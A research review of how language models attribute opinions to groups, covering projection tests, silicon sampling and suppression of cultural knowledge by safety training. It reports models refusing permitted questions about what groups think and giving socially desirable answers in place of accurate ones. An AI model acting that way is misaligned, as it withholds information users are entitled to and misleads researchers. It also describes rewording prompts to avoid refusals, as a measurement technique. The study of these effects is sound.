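In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025), eleven models read 400 everyday moral rules, drawn from sources such as advice columns and online confessions, and estimated how many people would agree with each. No model gave its own opinion, so the study can't show whether opinions influenced the estimates. The paper cites vicarious annotation as background, a method in which raters judge an item for themselves and also judge how other people would see it. This method seems a natural way to compare voiced and attributed answers.

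The study also lacks the survey answer. Its 100 human annotators had estimated how many people would agree, so it compares models' guesses with people's guesses. On a five-step scale, the models were usually 0.5 to 1.5 steps from the most common human guess. All eleven were closest to the guesses of people under 40. If those people were projecting, a model could match them by learning their misjudgements, without projecting anything itself. The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Adding descriptions of the options moved Llama 3.1 8B from about 0.8 steps away to about 2.5.

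*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) asked models to state a preference and estimate how many others shared it. The models underestimated agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 points. But agreement was measured across repeated answers from the same model, which are far more alike than answers from different people. If a model chooses tea 95 times out of 100 and estimates that 70% of others would, it appears to underestimate agreement by 25 points, although 70% might be accurate for people. Bose treats the result as an artefact and recommends comparing the estimates with an outside population.

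A model can also underestimate how many others share its assigned opinion. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), groups of AI agents discussed a policy that 80% of them privately opposed. Afterwards, the opponents estimated private opposition at 66.1% on average when GPT-4o-mini played them, 49.4% for GPT-4o and 41.7% for Kimi-K2.7. They had just watched other agents go along with the policy in public, which apparently influenced their estimates more than their own position did. This doesn't rule out a false consensus effect, which depends on how the two sides' estimates compare, because supporters of the policy might have given even lower estimates of the opposition.

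The best hint that a model's default character affects how it portrays other people comes from research on simulated chatbot users. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes models that play users and credit a chatbot with success where real users would have given up, as if the models were still partly acting as the helpful Assistant. The researchers identified a direction in the models' internal activity associated with the user's role. Shifting the activity along this direction could make the simulations more realistic, but it could also exaggerate users' behaviour and make them less distinct from one another. This evidence concerns playing a person, and a model asked to forecast an opinion might not have the same problem.

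### A test using all three answers

A better test would ask a model for its voiced answer S and its attributed answer A in separate conversations, so that neither reply could influence the other. It would do so for many questions with a known survey answer H, and then fit the equation

A = a + bH + cS

The coefficient c is how much the attributed answer changes for each one-point change in the voiced answer when the survey answer stays the same. Suppose Egyptians average 3 on two questions, and a model voices a 1 on the first and a 5 on the second. If it attributes 2.6 and 3.4 to Egyptians, the attributed answers differ by 0.8 and the voiced answers differ by 4, so c is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. Using many questions matters because on a single question, projection can look the same as a cautious guess near the middle of the scale.

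Krueger and Clement's measure tests whether the model projects *too much*, which a positive c would not show. The model gives its own answer too much weight if the answers it attributes to others are too high on average where it voices a high answer, and too low where it voices a low one.

A useful check is to compare two models on the same question about the same group. The survey answer is the same for both, so any flaw in the survey affects them equally. If the model that voices more liberal answers also consistently attributes more liberal answers to Egyptians, the result has the same form as Ross's comparison of signers and refusers.

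Wedgwood and colleagues collected all three answers, so much of the data already exists. But the "best matches your view" instruction in their forecasting prompt could produce a positive c by itself. A tendency to agree or to choose the first option would also push both answers in the same direction, so researchers would have to vary the wording and option order independently for the voiced and attributed questions.

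The way someone interprets a question can cause a similar problem. According to *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990), people show a larger false consensus effect on questions that leave more room for interpretation. Someone who takes "politics" to mean voting will probably rate it as more important, both to themselves and to others, than someone who takes it to mean party meetings. A model could likewise apply one reading of a question both when it gives its own answer and when it predicts a group's.

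### Telling projection from shared training text

Even a carefully measured c could be positive without projection, because the same training shapes both answers. If most of a model's training text about divorce comes from secular English-language writers, the model may voice a tolerant opinion and also overestimate how tolerant Egyptians are, without either answer influencing the other.

The values a model attributes to others could also influence the values it voices as its own. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that models copied human choices even when those choices revealed nothing about what people preferred, and even when the prompt described the behaviour as a bias. A model that attributes acceptance of divorce to most people might voice acceptance for that reason.

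Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, could distinguish between these explanations by changing only the voiced answer. Suppose a model rates divorce at 8 on a scale where 10 means "always justifiable", and attributes a 3.0 to Egyptians. Researchers train a copy to voice a 4, using examples that mention no other people. If the copy still attributes a 3.0 to Egyptians, shared text is the better explanation for the original correlation. If it now attributes a 2.6, the attributed answer has moved a tenth as much as the voiced one, which points to projection.

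Training could cause that change in other ways, for example by making the model prefer low numbers or by suggesting that disapproval of divorce is common. Researchers could therefore train a second copy on the same answers, presented as the opinions of a fictional character. If its estimate for Egyptians also fell to 2.6, the cause would be exposure to those opinions, whoever held them. If the model projects, a third copy trained to give 10 as its own answer should attribute more tolerance to Egyptians, and its answers to unrelated questions about Egyptians should not change. To test for influence in the other direction, researchers could train a copy on invented survey results and see whether its own answer moved toward them.

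An easier but weaker comparison uses models that developers have already changed. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) tests matched pairs of models, with and without post-training, on how well they reproduce the spread of opinion in surveys. With such pairs, researchers could check whether the answers a model attributes to groups moved towards the values that post-training had led it to voice as its own. But post-training also changes much else, including how models handle questions about groups.

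## Does training stop models from voicing what they know about a group?

In surveys, Libyans give homosexuality an average rating of 1.1 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). A chatbot told to answer as a Libyan may refuse the question because its knowledge of Libyan opinion is *suppressed* or because that knowledge is *missing*. Knowledge is suppressed if post-training left it intact but discouraged the model from making such statements in the first person, and missing if the model never learned accurate information. Both produce the same refusal, but rewording the prompt could bring out only suppressed knowledge.

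Suppression would also change how to interpret the gap between voiced and attributed values. A model might voice tolerance, or nothing, while attributing intolerance to Libyans, partly because training restricts what it says as "I" more than what it says about other people.

### Estimating a withheld answer

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) looked for suppression in 26 models, using 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index. They compared the models with respondents in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 47 questions, such as how important family is, as benign, 788 as moderate and 29 as sensitive. The sensitive questions cover topics that safety training commonly targets, including homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance.

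Fully post-trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. The difference was largest for ALLaM, an Arabic model, at 37.6 percentage points. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones.

The researchers estimated what a model would have said from the probabilities behind its first word. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so even when it is about to write "I cannot", it gives some probability to "1", "2" and the other valid answers. The researchers rescaled those probabilities to add up to 100% and took the average answer. Suppose a model gives answers 1 to 4 probabilities of 2%, 1%, 0.6% and 0.4%, and nearly everything else to the start of a refusal. Rescaled, these become 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, for an average of 1.85. If the survey average is 2.0, the error is 0.15 on a scale three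 points long, and the closeness score is 1 − 0.15/3 = 0.95.

On the sensitive questions, the answers that models withheld were closer to the surveys than the answers they gave freely, with closeness scores of 0.718 and 0.690. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the models had often formed a fairly accurate answer but that training kept them from giving it.

### How much weight the difference can bear

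The difference of 0.028 amounts to less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, or a quarter of a point on a ten-point one. The two kinds of answer were also measured differently. A withheld answer is an average, so it can fall between two options, where survey averages usually lie, while a free answer is a single option. But the difference was still 0.025 (p = 0.025) when the researchers used the probability method for both kinds of answer and compared them within each question.

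That test used only 29 questions. On a wider set of 222, which three AI judges had rated as sensitive, the difference in closeness disappeared, although the distribution of withheld answers still resembled the public's more than the distribution of free answers did. Zahraei and colleagues infer that suppression covers only the narrow topics that developers target. They may be right, but the difference would also fade on a larger set if the first result were due to chance.

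Uncertainty could produce a similar pattern. An uncertain model may be more likely to refuse and may also spread its probabilities more evenly, which would make it look more like a divided public even if it had no more information about that public. On the moderate questions, however, withheld answers were slightly less accurate than free ones, which counts against this explanation. A more direct test measured how much withheld answers favoured the most common answer in the country named in the prompt over the most common answers elsewhere. For most models the advantage was zero or slightly positive, so a model that refuses to answer as a Libyan may be withholding a view of the region rather than much knowledge specific to Libya.

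The probability method also has problems. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option that six older models ranked highest at the first word with the answer they then wrote. The two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest, and refusals were a major cause. Zahraei and colleagues found a match in 92.5% of cases, but they could check only the questions the models answered. When they reversed the option labels for one model, its closeness scores changed by 0.147 per question on average. These changes partly cancelled out, leaving a net shift of 0.070, more than twice the difference the method is meant to detect. Zahraei and colleagues warn against relying on the estimate for any single question.

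Some responses were also wrongly counted as refusals. Three people reviewed 500 supposed refusals and found that 136 contained an answer, often after a disclaimer such as "if I had to estimate, I would say 3". Removing the likely mistakes raised the difference in closeness from 0.025 to 0.030, so the mistakes did not cause the difference, but they do make the refusal rates less reliable.

The changes during training are more persuasive evidence. The developers of OLMo 3 32B published a version from each stage of training, and the table shows how these versions handled the sensitive questions when told to answer as a citizen of the country.

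| Version | Refusal rate | Closeness of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After training on example replies | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After training on preferred replies | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals almost quadrupled between the second version and the last, while accuracy rose and then held steady. If training had erased the model's knowledge, accuracy should have fallen. But a model could also keep its accuracy up by refusing questions it would have got wrong, so the researchers checked a smaller OLMo model using only the cases that all its versions had answered. Accuracy still rose, from 0.513 before post-training to 0.581 after training on preferred replies.

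### Suppressed answers and wrong ones

Zahraei and colleagues sorted the 29 sensitive questions by how often models refused them and how accurate the models' answers were. They class 11 as suppressed because models often refused them but were fairly accurate when they answered. Models readily answered another 9, mostly about gender equality, but got them wrong. Models rarely refused the remaining 9 and answered them accurately.

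A statistical clustering method also separated the 11 suppressed questions from the 9 that models got wrong, without a refusal cutoff chosen by hand. But the researchers themselves chose where to draw the line between accurate and inaccurate answers. They describe answers about LGBTQ+ people as reasonably accurate and those about gender equality as bad, even though the average closeness was 0.58 for both topics. The refusal rates clearly differed, at 42% for LGBTQ+ people and 22% for gender equality. Suppression and wrong information can therefore occur together, even on the same question.

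A model may also have knowledge of what Egyptians think and still answer poorly in Arabic because its general ability is weaker in that language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models in 13 places, in English and the local language, with questions that depended on local culture and questions that didn't. After controlling for weaker general ability in the local language, it found that models nearly always had better access to local knowledge in that language than in English. Not every refusal comes from safety training, either. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o declined 64% of questions about cities when the prompt didn't specify a culture. Cities aren't a particularly sensitive topic, so the model may have lacked the context to choose an answer.

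### Asking about the average person

If training mainly restricts first-person statements, then asking about other people should get round it. Zahraei and colleagues asked models either to imagine being a person of a given nationality or to say how an average person of that nationality would respond. Across all 26 models, the persona raised the refusal rate on sensitive questions in English from 21.8% with no nationality to 24.1%, while asking about the average person lowered it to 17.6%. The persona improved closeness by 0.031 over the version with no nationality, and asking about the average person improved it by 0.081.

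In one case, a version of OLMo 3 7B was asked to say, as a Jordanian, whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl, and it refused. When asked about the average Jordanian, it answered 3 on a four-point scale, which matches the survey average.

If training suppresses answers the model knows and the average-person prompt releases them, the refusals that remain should be on questions where the model knows less. The results matched this prediction. Withheld answers were closer to the surveys than freely given ones under the persona prompt, but further from them under the average-person prompt. This reversal occurred only on sensitive questions.

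The figures are less clear on whether the accuracy gain was also specific to those questions. The researchers say it was, and one of their comparisons shows almost no advantage for the average-person wording over the persona on benign questions, but another shows an advantage of 0.031. Since models seldom refuse benign questions, a gain of that size would probably come from something other than avoiding refusals, such as the general benefit of forecasting that Wedgwood and colleagues found.

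The average-person wording matched a group's average answers better than the persona did, but it matched the distribution of those answers slightly worse. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same proportions and 1 when they don't overlap at all, rose from 0.435 with the persona to 0.451 with the average person. Zahraei and colleagues attribute the increase to the average-person wording concentrating a model's probabilities around the mean. Their figures support this for moderate questions, but on sensitive ones the probabilities became more spread out. The match may therefore have worsened mostly on questions where there was little suppression to overcome.

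### What changes when nobody refuses

*Emulate or Estimate?* provides a test that doesn't depend on refusals. It used 59 questions about economic issues from a Pew Research Center survey of Americans, and three pairs of models, each with one model that had post-training and one that didn't. In one task, the models answered interview questions as members of a group, and another model sorted their answers into the survey's categories. In the other, they estimated what percentage of the group would choose each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the survey, before and after post-training.

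| Model | Speaking as members | Estimating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 → 0.458 | 0.236 → 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 → 0.372 | 0.278 → 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 → 0.427 | 0.223 → 0.185 |

Post-training made every model much worse at speaking as members of a group, while two of the three became better at describing the group. Knowledge can evidently survive in a model that no longer expresses it well in character. (The smallest model had little to preserve. Guessing equal percentages for every option would have scored 0.271.)

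Loss of variety would explain this change better than a ban on controversial statements. Such a ban should make Republicans and Democrats sound more alike, but the post-trained models portrayed the differences between groups as roughly twice their real size. Their answers also became far more repetitive, with word pairs 8 to 14 times as similar as before post-training. *SimBench* (2025) fits this account, since it found that post-trained models are less accurate than models without post-training on questions where people disagree.

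### Answers that sound good

Models can also withhold an unpopular view by giving a more respectable one instead of refusing to answer. When people do this in surveys, researchers call it *social desirability bias*. For example, people may overstate how often they vote or understate their prejudices. Models also answer personality questionnaires in ways that make them look good, and the same tendency could affect what they say on behalf of others.

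Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, gave three models the profiles of 5,441 invented Americans and ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. Nine of the questions had an answer that five annotators agreed was socially desirable, such as increasing spending to help people pay for health insurance. For each of the nine, the researchers measured how much further the simulated answers leaned towards the desirable end than real ones did, as a fraction of the scale or of all respondents. This *desirability gap* averaged 0.224 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.187 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.117 for Llama 3.1 70B.

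Psychologists reduce this bias in people by asking what someone else would think. Chapala and colleagues did the same by replacing "do you favor" with wording such as "How would this respondent assess". The table combines their results for questions where only this framing changed. In each pair of figures, the first is the change in the size of the desirability gap and the second is the change in Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real answers. Negative numbers are improvements.

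| Topic | Llama 8B: initial gap | Llama 8B: changes | GPT-4.1-mini: initial gap | GPT-4.1-mini: changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial diversity | 0.35 | −0.102 / −0.074 | 0.43 | −0.129 / −0.074 |
| Income inequality | 0.40 | −0.046 / −0.035 | 0.22 | −0.065 / −0.012 |
| Drug addiction | 0.30 | −0.119 / −0.036 | 0.30 | −0.062 / −0.024 |
| Gay marriage | 0.29 | −0.188 / −0.108 | 0.15 | −0.015 / −0.007 |
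| Admitting refugees | 0.42 | −0.084 / −0.044 | 0.29 | −0.094 / +0.013 |
| Health insurance | 0.42 | −0.093 / −0.052 | 0.20 | +0.035 / +0.024 |
| Climate change | −0.08 | +0.027 / −0.024 | 0.09 | −0.044 / −0.032 |
| Gun regulation | −0.33 | −0.032 / −0.018 | 0.05 | −0.024 / +0.014 |
| Gender roles | 0.24 | +0.060 / +0.044 | −0.05 | +0.009 / −0.059 |

Llama 8B and GPT-4.1-mini improved on both measures for racial diversity, income inequality, drug addiction and gay marriage. Llama 8B also improved on both for refugees and health insurance, and GPT-4.1-mini for climate change. The larger Llama model got slightly worse on average (+0.029 and +0.028). It already tended to split its answers between the extremes, while real respondents more often chose a middle option.

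The study's conclusions are more cautious than this table might suggest. Each question has thousands of simulated answers, so even GPT-4.1-mini's change of 0.015 on gay marriage is statistically significant, but that only shows that the wording affected this question. To judge whether the wording would help on other questions, the study also tests how consistent the effect is across all nine, which is a small sample. By that stricter test, third-person wording reliably improved both measures for Llama 8B, only the desirability gap for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither for Llama 70B.

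Desirability is also hard to separate from politics, because the desirable answer was the more left-leaning one on all nine questions. A wording that only made the models sound more conservative would have narrowed most of the gaps. The cleanest tests are therefore the two questions that divide liberals and conservatives least, and their results were mixed. Both models improved on drug addiction, but on gender roles Llama 8B got worse and GPT-4.1-mini had no desirability bias to remove. Gun regulation is mild evidence against a purely political shift, because Llama 8B started out too conservative on that question and moved slightly left.

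Chapala and colleagues suggest three reasons why the third person might help: the model may be less inclined to act as if someone is judging it, less inclined to agree with the user, or more inclined to predict than to play a part. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. They also warn that a closer match with a survey doesn't prove that the model knew the group's opinion all along.

Other remedies borrowed from psychology did worse. Telling GPT-4.1-mini that there were no "correct or desirable answers" widened its desirability gap by 0.065. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) tried a more indirect method, in which respondents judge short descriptions of people whose traits vary at random. In one experiment, respondents acted as landlords and rated how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. On a five-point scale, Germans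 rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who aren't trans, with everything else equal. Most of the post-trained models rated trans women higher, by up to 0.15 points. On a separate test with ambiguous questions, the same models still tended to choose stereotypical answers.

Weeber and colleagues think that explicit words like "trans" trigger favourable responses learned in post-training. That would explain why disguising a question's purpose helps with people but not with models. The evidence for the role of post-training is mixed. Llama 70B went from −0.18 to +0.05 after post-training, but a Mistral model went from +0.17 to +0.15.

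### When reticence is defensible

Developers have reasons to want some of this reticence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company intends its models to behave and which it has since reorganised, aims to prevent serious harm to users and others and to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". Either goal could justify a chatbot that doesn't volunteer opinions on homosexuality or religion. A chatbot also talks to many people, so its opinions could influence far more of them than any one person's would. And because the model isn't Libyan, declining to condemn homosexuality "as a Libyan" avoids attributing the majority's view to every Libyan.

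These reasons are much weaker when a user asks what Libyans think, because that question has a published answer that a student or aid worker may need. A model can report the answer without endorsing it, just as a pollster can. The 17.6% refusal rate for questions about the average person is therefore harder to defend than the 24.1% rate for personas. It is still reasonable for a model to decline to guess when it lacks good information, provided it gives that as the reason. But GPT-5 refused few questions and had the highest accuracy of the 26 models on sensitive ones, so a model can be cautious about its own opinions and still be helpful about other people's.

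When a model gives a socially acceptable answer on a group's behalf, a researcher can mistake it for the group's opinion. A refusal is less misleading because the user can at least see that something is missing. Developers may well want an assistant to speak warmly of refugees in its own voice, but the assistant is still wrong to attribute that warmth to voters who don't report it.

Zahraei and colleagues take no position on whether models should express the values they measured. They object that developers have decided this without asking the people concerned, and that the effects are uneven, since models were most accurate about Palestinians and also refused most often when asked about them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls for "a clear public framework" for how AI systems should behave. Such a framework could state separately when a model should withhold its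 own view and when it should withhold information about someone else's. Outsiders could then check whether training had kept the two separate.

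## What does research on simulated survey respondents add?

Some researchers and companies use the answers models attribute to people as a cheap replacement for surveys. This practice, called silicon sampling, works only if models represent groups and the individuals in them accurately enough. Tests of it therefore provide some of the most detailed measurements of attribution error.

### From a description to a sample

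Silicon sampling usually works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a set of profiles, often from participants in a real survey. One might describe a 34-year-old American woman with a university degree.
2. A program turns each profile into sentences such as "I am female."
3. The model receives the profile, a survey question and the answer options, and picks an option.
4. The model answers the remaining questions as the same person.
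5. The researcher repeats this for every profile and tabulates the answers like those of a human sample.

Asking a model each survey question separately can produce simulated respondents who contradict themselves. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, point out that most researchers ask questions this way. Only the profile then connects the answers, so the same simulated woman could call God very important in her life and later describe herself as an atheist. Kumagae and Kaneko's own prompts include up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers.

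Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced and named the method in their 2023 paper *Out of One, Many*, where they tested it on GPT-3. They gave the model short backstories based on the profiles of participants in the American National Election Studies and found that the simulated answers were related to one another in much the same way as real ones. In their hardest test, GPT-3 received eleven of a participant's answers and supplied a twelfth. But Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that Argyle's team compared patterns across the whole sample and did not check whether GPT-3 was right about each person.

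Later researchers got less encouraging results. They found that simulated answers varied too little, changed with the wording of the prompt and leaned towards socially desirable options. Wang and colleagues also found that the answers often resembled outsiders' imitations of a group.

### Describing a group and producing its members

A language model can report a group's opinions by stating percentages, or it can answer as many individual members, whose answers are then counted. If the model estimates that 70% of a group favour a policy, about 70% of the simulated members should favour it too. But if the model always gives the most likely answer, every simulated member will favour it.

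Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) gave the first clear demonstration of this difference in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They told models how likely a biased coin was to land heads and had them simulate a flip. Even with this information, the probabilities the models assigned to "H" and "T" as the next word were often far from the stated odds. Models did much better when they wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the odds directly.

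The researchers then asked five models about the opinions of groups such as Democrats, women and people in particular countries. The questions covered political and social attitudes and, for Americans, interest in 235 books. Models either stated the percentage choosing each option or wrote out 30 simulated answers. The *knowledge-to-simulation gap* compares the errors of the two methods, measured as total variation distances:

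gap = (distance of simulated answers from the survey ÷ distance of stated percentages from the survey) − 1

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 simulated answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 21% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 35% |
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | 44% |

Claude Opus described the groups best but simulated them slightly worse than GPT-3.5 did. GPT-3.5 had the smallest gap mainly because its descriptions were poor, so a small gap isn't a sign of a good model.

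Chance could account for part of the gap. Even 30 answers drawn at random from the real group would differ from the group's true percentages by 0.115 on average. If this error combined with Claude Opus's own error of 0.226 as independent errors do, the total would be about 0.25, a gap of 12%. By the same rough calculation, chance could explain most of GPT-3.5's gap but only about a quarter of Claude Opus's.

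Next-word probabilities matched the surveys worst. GPT-4's were at a distance of 0.550 from the survey results, compared with 0.363 for giving every option an equal share. Meister and colleagues found that these probabilities concentrate on one or two options. This is another reason to be cautious about Zahraei and colleagues' estimates of withheld answers, which relied on such probabilities.

Half the prompts included real results for five similar questions, so the stated percentages did not come purely from the models' own knowledge. Including these results improved the simulated answers of every model except GPT-3.5. It also reduced a stereotype about reading, in which models playing Democrats said they were "very likely" to read a given book 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats.

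On the American questions, GPT-4 was 0.204 away from the survey results, compared with 0.250 for people who guessed the percentages. Meister and colleagues find GPT-4's smaller error unimpressive, since nobody would replace a survey with people's guesses about one another.

Newer models show the same difference. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of Americans. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from real answers was between 0.056 and 0.090 when the models gave one answer per simulated person, and between 0.011 and 0.023 when they gave a probability for each option. On the World Values Survey, Sonnet's divergence was 0.274 with single answers and 0.037 with probabilities.

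### Why simulated people are too alike

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of variety in current models. It tests 20 models on 12 tasks, including predicting people's moves in economic games and their answers to a personality questionnaire. For nine tasks, it compared the spread of a model's predictions for many individuals with the spread of the real responses. The standard deviation of the leading general-purpose models' predictions was between 0.53 and 0.70 times that of the human responses.

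Centaur-70B, a Llama model further trained on data from psychology experiments, had a spread of 0.93. It ranked second of the 20 models at matching whole populations but eighteenth at predicting individuals. Claude Opus 5 ranked first at predicting individuals, and its average answers were closest to people's, but it had the smallest spread (0.53). Centaur was the only model compared that was trained on behavioural data, so other models trained this way may not have a similarly wide spread.

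Good predictions should vary somewhat less than the answers they predict. If people's profiles account for a quarter of the variance in their answers, the best possible predictions from those profiles would have a quarter of the real variance, and so half the real standard deviation. A simulated population, however, should vary as much as the real one. Even models trained on real answers lose some of the variation. Ku and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard statistical method, on Taiwanese survey responses, and its predictions had 0.72 of the human spread. The three language models they tested had between 0.67 and 0.85.

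A model may give the most likely answer each time it simulates a member of a group, even if it can predict that the members disagree. Low variety in a simulated sample is therefore weak evidence that the model represents them as alike.

### What simulated people's answers track

A simulated respondent's profile usually contains a country, demographic details and perhaps a political affiliation. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* tested which of these details matter, using 42 questions from the European Social Survey and 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. For each question, the study correlated the simulated country averages with the real ones. When Qwen 2.5 7B received only a respondent's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, the same as with the name alone. More detailed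 profiles did not consistently improve it.

Within countries, the simulated answers had almost nothing to do with the respondents they were meant to represent. The median correlation was at most 0.028, although a regression on five demographic characteristics reached 0.21. Qwen did no better when predicting a person than when playing one. (Both models in the study were small, so larger ones might use the profiles better.)

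Some apparent errors about countries came from the answer scale. Qwen ranked countries backwards on 11 questions, with the worst correlation (−0.82) on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On 10 of the 11, the numbers on the scale ran against the direction of the question, and the prompt didn't explain what they meant. A researcher who missed this might wrongly conclude that Qwen thinks the least accepting countries are the most accepting. On a smaller set of questions, labelling the two ends of the scale largely removed the problem.

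Chen and colleagues compared simulated people with a *demographic lookup*. Given traits such as someone's age, sex and education, the lookup returns the most common answer among real people like them. The researchers built it from half the survey respondents and tested it on others. It predicted 58.9% of Americans' answers correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched that when it gave probabilities, and none of the four models did better. On the World Values Survey, the lookup got 38.8% right, while the models got between 17.0% and 24.9% when they gave single answers and at most 27.7% when they gave probabilities.

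Demographics also predicted the models' simulated answers far better than they predict real people's answers. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers. A model could produce such a result even if it got each group's majority view right. Suppose 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals trust banks, so that politics explains 1% of the variation. If the model gives every simulated person their group's majority answer, all of the conservatives and none of the liberals will trust banks, and politics will explain all of the variation.

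Whatever its cause, the exaggeration would mislead anyone who relied on the simulated answers. When Chen and colleagues used those answers to identify the demographic group with the most extreme view, they picked the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it, to separate a model's ability to predict the average from its ability to predict how a person differs. If people rate jazz at 60 out of 100 on average and one man rates it at 85, his deviation is +25. A model that predicts 60 for everyone will look fairly accurate without using any information about him.

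Ahn and colleagues applied this test to predictions from four earlier projects, including the GPT-3 predictions that Argyle's team had released. Predicting the average for everyone beat the language model in all four, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. GPT-3 scored 75.3, compared with 76.6 for the average. This comparison puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage because its answers varied about as much as people's, and realistic variety lowers accuracy when a model knows little about each individual. The models' predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variance in people's deviations, with GPT-3's explaining the most.

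People don't always answer consistently, so nobody could predict their deviations perfectly. In one of the four datasets, about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly a month apart, and 61% of the variance in their deviations was stable. The language model accounted for 5%. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz but dislikes coriander. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

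A simulated sample can have the right percentages on every question and still consist of unrealistic people. In a hypothetical country, half the population is religious and opposes divorce, and the other half is secular and accepts it. If a program draws each answer independently at random from the correct percentages, half of its simulated people will be either religious and accept divorce or secular and oppose it, although nobody in the country is like that.

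Kumagae and Kaneko measure this problem with the *respondent coverage gap*. For each real person, they find the simulated person whose answers to 100 questions are most similar and record the distance. They then divide the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the people who are hardest to match, by the 95th percentile of the distances between each real person and the nearest other real person. A score of 1 means the simulated people resemble real ones as closely as another human sample would.

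| Source of the 100 people | World Values Survey (US) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random draws that keep correlations between questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Random draws, each question separate | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

All six models did worse than drawing each answer separately at random. Some produced simulated people clustered around typical respondents, while others produced people unlike anyone in the survey. Correcting the percentages on every question made the models better than the separate draws, but not better than draws that kept the correlations between answers. Showing a model all of its simulated person's earlier answers also helped in every case, but still did not make it better than the draws that kept correlations.

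The simple methods have an advantage in most of these comparisons because they use real answers to the questions being predicted, which a researcher studying a new question wouldn't have. The European study provides a fairer test, because it also predicted each country's averages from those of its neighbours, without using any data from the country itself. This method ranked countries better than Qwen with full profiles (a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.44) and about as well as Qwen with only the country's name. Its typical error was less than a third of Qwen's with full profiles (0.056 against 0.180 of the scale).

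These studies suggest that models describe groups more accurately than the individuals in them. When a model answers as a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum, Egypt, his nationality may shape the reply far more than his age or marriage does. A researcher who wants to know what values a model attributes to Egyptians should therefore ask it for their average answer or for the percentage who would choose each answer. If the researcher instead simulates individual Egyptians and counts their answers, the results also reflect the model's difficulty in producing variety, which can make the values it attributes to Egyptians look more stereotyped than they are.

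### Predicting what people believe about one another

The beliefs that models attribute to people can include beliefs about others in their country. In a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, but on average people thought only 43% of others in their country would. Psychologists call this kind of widespread misjudgement *pluralistic ignorance*.

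Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, had four models estimate how willing people in each country think others are to pay for climate action. The models did not estimate people's own willingness to pay, which some prompts supplied along with facts such as national income and average age.

Given only a country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by an average of 7.6 percentage points and Llama 4 Maverick by 8.1. Adding people's actual willingness reduced both errors to about 5.4. Given all the available information, Claude was about as accurate as a regression trained on other countries' results (errors of 4.6 and 4.8 points, respectively).

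GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash became less accurate when they were given the true willingness. GPT-4o mini's average error rose from 9.0 points to 13.8, and Gemini's from 13.0 to 14.9. Both relied too heavily on the figure and so overestimated how accurately people judge their compatriots. With all the information, they estimated the average gap between actual and perceived willingness at 15 and 14 points, respectively, when it was 29.

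Claude's predicted gaps correlated with the real ones at 0.77, but both are calculated using the survey's figure for willingness, so the average errors are better evidence. Comparing Claude's predictions with a fixed rule, such as subtracting 29 points from every country's willingness, would also help.

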